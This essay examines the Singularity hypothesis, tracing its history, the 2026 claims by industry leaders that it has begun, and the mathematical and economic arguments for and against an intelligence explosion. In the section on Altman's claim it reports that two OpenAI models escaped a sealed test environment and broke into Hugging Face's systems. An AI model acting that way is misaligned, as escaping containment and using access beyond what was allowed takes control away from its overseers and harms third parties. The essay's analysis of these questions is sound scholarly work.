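# The Singularity Hypothesis and the Claim That It Is Imminent

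## What the Singularity hypothesis says and who says it has begun

The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that machines able to improve machines will speed up progress until they leave human intelligence far behind. The Singularity is the point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for humans to follow or predict. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and for most of its history mainly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists discussed it. In 2026 it appeared in podcasts, a letter to investors and a lecture to central bankers as a description of the present. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the founders of the payments company Stripe and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic all said that the Singularity had begun.

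The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no well-defined value, such as zero for 1/*x*. Its first known use for human history is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This is one sentence in a 49-page obituary, in Ulam's words rather than von Neumann's, and it does not mention thinking machines.

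The idea of an "intelligence explosion" came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician. In 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would follow and that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

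The present use of the term owes most to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He argued that machines running such experiments even faster would open an equally large gap between themselves and humans. He called the result "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

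The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. As Kahn (2026) recounts in *Welcome to the singularity*, Kurzweil added the idea that humans would merge with computers through brain interfaces and nanotechnology, and he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045.

### Three meanings of one word

The term "Singularity" refers to three different ideas. Good's intelligence explosion is a mechanism in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, at growing speed. Vinge's idea is a limit on what people can know. He noted that writers of serious science fiction already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their careful extrapolations kept ending in things they could not imagine. The remark that Ulam recorded is about a trend, the steady acceleration of technical change, and Kurzweil bases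 his forecasts on the same trend.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Change can speed up for decades without superhuman machines. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas Vinge himself saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb. Prediction could also fail without an intelligence explosion. One machine much smarter than its makers would be enough, even if it never built a successor, because people cannot foresee plans they could not have devised. Vinge distinguished a mind like ours running very fast from a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed would not reach human insight even after a thousand years of experience.

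Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2007 that the three ideas also conflict with each other. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of superhuman machines, which nobody could do if Vinge were right that the future beyond that point is unpredictable. Kurzweil's smooth curves are also inconsistent with the sudden upswing that Good expected. So evidence for one idea may not support the others. A year of unusually fast software development would be some evidence for accelerating change, but little evidence about whether machines can keep the acceleration going by themselves.

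### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Steady acceleration is exponential growth, in which a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its size, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, and its doubling time stays constant. An explosion is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with *x*. The simplest case is d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². Starting from *x* = 1 at *t* = 0, its solution is *x* = 1/(1 − *kt*), which has no finite value at *t* = 1/*k*.

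Take two quantities that both start at 1 and both reach 2 after ten years:

| Years elapsed | Exponential (doubles every 10 years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and their total never passes 20 years, no matter how many are added. Year 20 is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The exponential column has no such point, because its doublings continue forever. Any stretch of an exponential curve looks like any other once the scale is adjusted, so no date on the curve marks the beginning of anything.

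No physical quantity becomes infinite. If one followed the right-hand column for a while, something would slow it down before year 20, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, or the time that experiments take. The finite date marks where the formula stops being usable. The row for year 5 matters more in practice, because the exponential is slightly ahead at that stage and an observer who looked only at levels could not tell which process was under way. A doubling time that keeps shrinking would point to the process in the right-hand column.

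People who talk about the Singularity describe its growth loosely. Vinge wrote of new intelligences arriving "on a still-shorter time scale", which suggests the growth in the right-hand column, but then called the process "an exponential runaway". According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word Singularity and prefers "the AI exponential". Taken literally, that phrase describes growth without a singularity.

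### Doing a task, understanding it, being conscious

A second confusion is over what it means to call a machine intelligent. People may mean that it can do a certain task, that it understands what it is doing as people do, or that it is phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that machine. Suppose an AI system produces a proof of a theorem. We can check whether the proof is correct. It is harder to tell whether the system grasps what the theorem is about in the way a mathematician who has spent years among other mathematicians does, and a correct proof does not settle that question. It is harder still to tell whether the system feels anything while it works, and there is no agreed test for this.

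Good's definition concerns only the first of these, since it covers what a machine can do. Vinge was less careful to separate them and wrote of computers that are "awake" as well as superhumanly intelligent. He allowed that if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right about machine minds, "we might never see a Singularity". In that case, he thought, engineers would fail to automate the design of increasingly complex hardware, performance would level off in the early 2000s, and no computer would ever wake up.

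That inference has a gap. In his best-known argument, Searle assumes that a man who understands no Chinese could still give perfect answers in it by following rules for shuffling the characters. A machine could presumably design a better chip in the same way, without understanding chips, and Good's loop requires only the chip. Vinge's worry holds if good design work depends on understanding or consciousness, but that would need a separate argument.

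Much the same mixture appears in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), where Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answer no. They observe that a large language model (an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language) has fixed parameters after training and learns nothing from later use. It has no body, no needs and no stake in anything. They argue that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, so it makes no sense to say that one has overtaken the other. But they grant that these systems outperform nearly all of us at drafting a contract or writing code.

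The point about fixed parameters is weaker than it looks, because Good's machine designs other machines and does not have to rewrite itself while running. Riemer and Peter make a stronger point when they add that every improvement still happens inside a training or engineering process that humans start. Evidence can settle that claim, since it concerns who does the work in AI laboratories.

### The announcements of 2026

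Musk was the first to make the claim, saying on a podcast in early January that "we have entered the technological singularity". He compared it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. LaPresse (2026) reported the remarks on 7 January, along with the news that his company xAI had just closed a $20 billion funding round. His account combined all three meanings of the term: AI growing exponentially, surpassing human intelligence and passing a point of no return. His claim has since varied in strength. On 31 January, reacting to a social network on which AI agents post to one another, he wrote of "just the very early stages of the singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported. In late July he returned to the stronger claim that "We are in the Singularity".

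Musk's companies need investors to believe in AI, and he has a poor record of predicting dates. Electrek (2026), a trade site openly critical of him, reported that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 after 2025 passed.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the most guarded statement of the year. On 19 May he closed Google's annual developer event with "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* that Google debated the line beforehand. Hassabis explained the remark in a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June. He uses "the Singularity" to mean the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expects in 2030, give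 or take a year. He thinks that in ten years people will look back on the present as its foothills.

Hassabis uses "Singularity" to mean a historical period, with no particular mechanism and no wall beyond which the future can't be predicted. By his own account, much work remains before it begins. He was speaking on a day when Google had products to sell, but at Stanford he also complained that some of his peers speak with far too much certainty, and wondered whether raising money was part of the reason.

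Altman made the claim on 25 July, on the podcast *Relentless*: "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Zahn (2026) explained the milestone to ABC's audience as technology that can improve itself, but Altman does not define the term in the quoted remarks.

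Altman's earlier writing is a better guide to what he means. His June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", describes a gradual transformation in which each new capability soon seems routine. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that he was not yet claiming fully automated self-improvement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this with Kurzweil's version, in which the break is unmistakable, and points out that if the Singularity feels like normal life, any new capability can count as a sign of it. Altman therefore uses the term to mean accelerating change, which is the hardest meaning to refute, and OpenAI sells the technology driving that change.

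In a letter to investors dated 19 August, Stripe (2026) announced the purchase of OpenRouter, which routes requests between AI models. The brothers Patrick and John Collison signed it with Will Gaybrick, another senior executive. "We decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity," they wrote, and they had run the company on that basis since. Kahn quotes them as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity", but that phrase is not in the letter, and they were describing a management decision. They called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked, distanced themselves from "millenarian forecasts", and explained that they had seen a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies.

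An inflection is a bend in a curve, so the word supports only a claim of accelerating change. Stripe has a clear commercial interest here, since 88% of the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI firms build on it. The letter's signers also had to justify a purchase that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported at more than $8 billion, and they cited unpredictable times as a reason to keep the company private.

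Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the strongest claim. "The singularity is here," he told economists and bankers in a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October, citing "convincing evidence that it has now begun". The text appeared two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity more clearly than any of the other speakers, as AI systems drastically raising the pace of scientific and technical progress as a whole, until humans find it hard to keep up. He supported this definition with two quotations from Vinge.

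Clark's definition only partly matches Vinge's. In the Vinge passage that Clark read out, *greater-than-human intelligence* drives the progress, but AI systems that were merely numerous, quick and useful would meet Clark's own definition. He also used a softer phrase, "the early stages of the singularity", in the newsletter's introduction. Clark acknowledged his own interests, describing himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it, and he wrote of his own culpability. A company that sells frontier AI gains when finance ministries take the technology seriously, though sales pitches don't ordinarily promise "great peril" along with great wealth.

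Speakers with these interests may still be right, but the interests are a reason to examine what the speakers cited rather than treat their announcements as evidence.

### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered Altman and Musk within days in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that none of the executives has said what "Singularity" means, then argues that the world in July 2026 meets none of the candidate definitions.

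If the Singularity means an age of abundance, as Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis promise, Marcus says it has not come. He points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. If it means technology growing beyond human control, he says people can still switch the systems off and mostly choose not to out of greed. He does not count the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, because a person at OpenAI launched the test and a physical firewall or ordinary safeguards would have stopped it. If it means humans merging with computers, as Kurzweil has it, it clearly has not happened yet. If it means that nobody can foresee the future any more, Marcus doubts that too, but he offers little support beyond another person's post dismissing the talk as publicity.

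He focuses mostly on Good's definition, a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. He argues that such a machine should manage ten tasks that Marcus had listed for a bet 18 months earlier, and by his count current AI could do two at most. He expects no such machine this decade and doubts that any single moment will ever deserve to be called the Singularity, though he allows that "foothills" is a safer term.

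This reply is convincing against the claim that the Singularity is complete. But Altman and Clark claim that it has *started*, and most of the reply doesn't address that. A process that ends in abundance, or in machines beyond anyone's control, would show neither in its first year. The test drawn from Good is also stricter than his mechanism requires. A machine needs to be good at AI research to help design its successor, but it doesn't need to write great novels. The count of two in ten is also out of date. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI published 722 machine-written mathematical papers that addressed more than 370 open problems. The complaint about definitions still holds. Of the speakers in 2026, only Clark and Hassabis offered a definition that an outsider could hold them to, and their definitions differ.

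### Three claims inside "the Singularity is imminent"

For an intelligence explosion to be close, machines would have to be able to do AI research, which means choosing promising ideas, running the experiments, judging the results and building the next system. They already do some of this. The full version is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, generation after generation, with little or no human help. In August Axios reported that the industry had not reached it, and that humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

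The feedback would also have to sustain itself. A company could hand all its research to machines and still see progress slow if new ideas became harder to find faster than the machines got better at finding them, or if every experiment had to wait for scarce chips. Clark told his audience in Bangkok that research productivity had been falling for half a century while the number of researchers grew. He believes that AI will reverse the decline. The two columns of the table differ in whether AI can do so *for AI research*, with each round of improvement sustaining the next.

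It would also have to happen within a few years. People who agree about the rest can differ by decades on the timing. Marcus accepts that superintelligence may arrive some day and could then escape control, but he disagrees with Altman mainly about when.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, has a more basic objection, based on his long study of how scientists pass on their skills. He holds that people become intelligent by living in a society and learning its language from the inside, and that a machine that doesn't take part in that life lacks something that no amount of computing power will supply.

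## The argument from machines that design better machines

Good needed only a few lines to argue for an intelligence explosion. Broken into steps, the argument goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
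4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So once people build one ultraintelligent machine, machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. Good left the fourth unstated, but if people can design a machine that designs better than they do, that machine can presumably improve on itself, and its successor can do the same. The fifth is weaker than it looks, because "better" may mean only slightly better, and an endless run of tiny improvements can add up to very little. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if the improvements stay large enough.

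### From AI to AI+ to AI++

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, rebuilt the argument so that a critic would have to say which step was wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is then:

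1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

All four lines include the proviso "absent defeaters". The time limits are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Someone could therefore accept every line and still have no reason to expect a Singularity this decade.

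He gives two reasons for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a biological machine, which engineers should eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. He measures intelligence by behavior alone, so he can set aside whether the machine is conscious.

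The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers notes that some methods of making intelligence, such as human reproduction, don't produce more intelligent results with practice. Simulating a brain more faithfully might not lead past human level either. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and they can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer, so he expects AI+ to follow.

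The third premise is Good's idea in a form that can be checked. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some margin, say 10 percent. If every system in the line can build a successor that beats it by at least the same margin, the line eventually reaches AI++. At 10 percent a step, a hundredfold increase takes 49 steps. Each step assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

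Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a general measure of intelligence. For example, if people can build a system that programs better than they do, and if each gain in programming ability brings a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems that program well, then programming ability will explode. The ability to do science or make peace may also explode, depending on how closely it tracks programming ability, which Chalmers regards as an open question.

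A "defeater" is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, a shortage of energy or money, a ban, and lack of interest. An AI+ might also decline to build a successor if it saw that doing so was against its interests. Chalmers thinks that failures of motivation are the most likely defeaters. When he raised the subject at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to stop the work, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build the machines first.

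The proviso makes his conclusion more likely to be true but less informative. Every statement in the argument could still be true if AI companies ran out of electricity next year and progress stopped.

### Gains that hold up and gains that shrink

Logic takes Chalmers from his premises to his conclusion. It cannot supply the proportionality thesis, which is a claim about how hard intelligence is to build. He describes the way it could fail: a 10 percent gain in intelligence might allow only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Starting both sequences at 1 gives:

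| Generation | Each gain is 10 percent | Each gain is half the last (10, 5, 2.5 percent ...) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 |

In the right-hand column, every machine designs a better machine, as Good supposed, and the process ends about 21 percent above where it began. The first generation is the same in both columns, so observers could not tell from a successful first round of self-improvement which process was under way.

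Some cases fall in between. If each generation's gain is 10 percent divided by the generation's number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on), the total grows without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double, compared with eight at a steady 10 percent.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, raised the problem of shrinking gains in a symposium on Chalmers's paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his definitions already require each system to beat its creator by a fixed margin. That is logically correct, but it leaves open whether such systems will exist. Chalmers added that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

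His own evidence for it is thin. He observes that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, points out that this is a single observation from the dawn of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make, and that it cannot show what happens after fifty rounds. The observation also concerns design ability, which is not the same as intelligence. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And as far as anyone knows, Turing's machines couldn't design anything.

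A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that shows the same weakness. A superteacher is a teacher who is better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and human brains can only absorb so much. Chalmers reports the parody with some admiration and suggests that AI design may differ from teaching in these respects. Perhaps it does, since engineers can replace a machine's architecture but not a pupil's brain. But that is a fact about machines, and the two arguments have the same form.

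### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide public, put the dispute into an equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence. *O* is "optimization power", the amount of design effort going into improving the system, weighted by its quality. *R* is "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Any growth at all fits this equation, so the substance lies in what one assumes about *O* and *R*. Suppose the machine does the design work and *O* rises in proportion to *I*. Then recalcitrance decides everything:

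| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance ... | Rate of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/*I* | proportional to *I*² | hyperbolic growth |
| stays constant | proportional to *I* | exponential growth |
| rises in step with *I* | constant | linear growth |
| rises as *I*² | proportional to 1/*I* | growth that keeps slowing |

Bostrom's explosive model uses the first row. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if the human designers alone could double the system's intelligence every 18 months and the machine initially contributes as much effort as they do.

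Bostrom used history to argue that improvement gets easier as the machine gets smarter. Hardware and software together had been doubling in capacity about every 18 months, so if the effort behind this was roughly constant, recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/*I*. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists found that keeping up with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

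Thorstad is right about the effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. Effort per *doubling* rose eighteen times, whereas recalcitrance is effort per *unit*. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so the last one added around a million times as many transistors as the first, and each extra transistor took far less research effort. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors, and design effort grew with it, Bostrom's equation would still give hyperbolic growth, only somewhat slower than he supposed. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence has not grown in step with hardware.

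Bostrom gave further reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as the possibility that a system could read the entire Library of Congress, run on more hardware, or benefit from one decisive software insight. Thorstad finds it plausible that the first two would improve a system but sees no reason to think they would produce superintelligence. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of that chapter, added that unused hardware and unread data offer only one-off gains. A decisive insight is possible, but Thorstad fairly says that supposing there will be one does little more than restate the hypothesis.

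### The time each generation takes

Bostrom's equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in rounds. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, showed in 2026 that this makes a mathematical singularity much harder to reach. If the length of each round, called the generation time, is six months, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

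A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. In a hypothetical case described by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into four years. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total grows without limit. Ord finds that if the rounds do shrink fast enough, even a fixed or slowly diminishing gain per round produces a singularity, provided the gains add up without limit.

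Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Agents can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better way of training the model takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He sketches a more plausible course in which growth starts out exponential at human speed, accelerates as generations get shorter, becomes exponential again at a faster rate once they can get no shorter, and finally levels off. This removes the literal infinity from most versions of the hypothesis but rules out very few of the outcomes people worry about, because the later stages could still be far beyond human ability.

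### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. His five objections are only to the growth that is supposed to follow.

Because sustained hyperbolic growth is rare, Thorstad begins by giving it a low prior probability and asking for correspondingly strong evidence. As a caution, he cites a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. It is fair to demand strong evidence from anyone who predicts hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude. The demand has less force against predictions of sustained exponential growth, because Moore's law is an example of such growth,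 and Thorstad relies on it himself.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

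That last point seems right, and it is a good reason to expect each unit of research effort to achieve less over time. But in Good's loop the effort also grows, because every improvement yields better or more numerous researchers. Drug companies had no such loop, since a new heart medicine cannot do the research for the next one. The outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty, which economists have tried to estimate for AI software.

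The objection from bottlenecks rests on simple arithmetic. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and one-tenth can't, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. Speeding up the nine-tenths tenfold makes the whole about five times faster. For AI, the slow tenth might be building factories, generating power or waiting for experiments to finish. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck that is hard to remove would slow self-improvement.

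A bottleneck would limit the speedup, and this is probably his best argument against an explosion without limit, but the limit in his own example is a factor of ten. Ord points out that if AI research ran ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of human progress. Even with such a bottleneck, the world could change in very strange ways within a decade.

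The fourth objection is that growth will run into physical limits. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips that draw more power overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers had already accepted that the laws of physics set a limit, and he counts shortages of resources among his defeaters. But he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the maximum possible intelligence. Growth must end somewhere, but it would have to end close to the human level to prevent superintelligence, and the width of transistors doesn't show that it will. Thorstad's constraints are more relevant to how fast intelligence could grow, especially where each improvement needs new hardware.

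Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but Thorstad thinks hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. If this holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

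The example is a good objection to anyone who infers intelligence from hardware trends. It is a weaker objection to Good, because for most of those fifty years chips were not designing their successors. The linear gains also depend partly on the choice of scale. The survey used Elo ratings for chess and Go, and Ord points out that these are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the expected odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. This does not explain the results for weather forecasts or oil reservoirs, which are not measured in Elo.

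The choice of scale is a problem for both sides. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. He can only ask for a measure that fits our intuitions about who is smarter than whom. Neither "33 million times more intelligent" nor the claim that each generation will be 10 percent more intelligent than the last therefore has a settled meaning. If a quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, however, so does its logarithm, so a true singularity remains on a logarithmic scale. Growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date may no longer be faster than exponential on that scale.

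Together, the objections make unlimited growth look improbable and give good reason to expect gains to shrink at some point, but they don't show that the shrinking starts early.

### The retreat to a shorter burst

Thorstad's critics have mostly stopped defending the extreme scenarios. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement may still change AI capabilities within a short time and in ways that matter for safety. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) similarly separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, with much stronger arguments for it and much less compelling objections. They also defend the strong version, using a mathematical model and data on progress in machine learning.

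Most of Thorstad's objections don't rule out the burst, because it is compatible with shrinking gains. If the first generation improves on its predecessor by 100 percent and each later gain is half the one before (50 percent, 25 percent, and so on), the sequence levels off like the earlier one, but at nearly five times the starting point. It passes four times the starting point by the fourth generation, which would take one year at three months per generation. Good would not have called this an explosion, but it might be fast enough to cause serious trouble for people trying to test and control these systems.

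Extra speed and extra numbers could enlarge such a burst even if the machines got no cleverer. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. People disagree about how much numbers alone would add. In an online discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented AI researcher. He argued that copies of her might be worth more than the same number of new recruits, because a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. A commenter replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all her blind spots. Both sides accept that a few copies would probably add up, but that may not hold for a million copies, and the strong version of the argument relies on something closer to that number.

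The weaker claim is more credible, but less follows from it. Thorstad had already noted that arguments for catastrophe are weaker without an intelligence explosion. If progress is slower, rival AI projects have time to catch up and governments have time to react, so it is harder to argue that a single system would take control of the world. If the machines are less powerful, someone has to explain in detail how they could do irreparable harm. A fivefold improvement in a year could be dangerous without making human intelligence irrelevant, and whether it counts as a "Singularity" depends on which definition one uses.

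### What the argument leaves to measurement

Reasoning from definitions can show that if machines become able to design machines, and the gains hold up over enough generations, superintelligence follows unless something intervenes. It also gives some reason to doubt that human intelligence is a natural ceiling. It cannot show how large the gains will be, how long each generation will take or when the process will start, and the claim that the Singularity is imminent depends on all of these.

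The gains from machines designing better machines are hard to measure. Thorstad complained that Chalmers had generalized from one point on a curve, and the same complaint applies to anyone who generalizes from this year's gains, whether they are large or small. Ord proves a version of this objection, showing that without strong assumptions about the form of the growth, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity at any date, though many would take the growth for hyperbolic. Near the borderline between growth that explodes and growth that doesn't, small differences in the gains lead to completely different outcomes, and measurements of intelligence are rough.

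Ord still considers such measurements to be evidence, though limited, and wants to know how the returns are changing as well as how high they are. He also suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) and the later stage in which it practices on tasks with checkable answers.

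## Growth models of AI research

Whether machines that design machines can sustain their gains depends on how research effort turns into progress. Economists have studied this relation in human research for decades, and most quantitative work on an intelligence explosion borrows their equation. Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Applied to AI, it replaces Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which concerned intelligence in general, with a relation between quantities that people can try to measure.

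The quantity that grows is software efficiency, *A*, meaning how much performance developers get from a given amount of compute (the computing power used to train, run and experiment with AI systems). A training method that reaches the same performance with half the compute doubles *A*. The equation is:

growth rate of *A* = *k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*R* is research input, in the simplest version the number of researchers, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ reflects the loss from working in parallel. Twice as many researchers rarely make twice the progress in a month, because some duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by about 52 percent. The exponent β reflects how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, every doubling of efficiency cuts the same team's growth rate by 29 percent. The growth rate therefore keeps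 falling if the team stays the same size, and holding it steady requires an ever larger team.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that compute stays fixed, because new chips take too long to arrive. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *R* then rises in step with *A*, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of *A* = *k* · *A*^(λ−β)

Economists usually compare λ and β using the ratio *r* = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. Progress then accelerates without added compute, which is why people call this a software-only intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, each improvement yields less than the next one requires, and progress slows.

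### From r to a date

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the last, so the second takes about 5.6 months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last, so the second takes about 6.7 months.

| Doublings completed | Efficiency multiplied by | Years if *r* = 1.2 | Years if *r* = 1 | Years if *r* = 0.8 |
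|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 3.7 | 5 | 8.3 |
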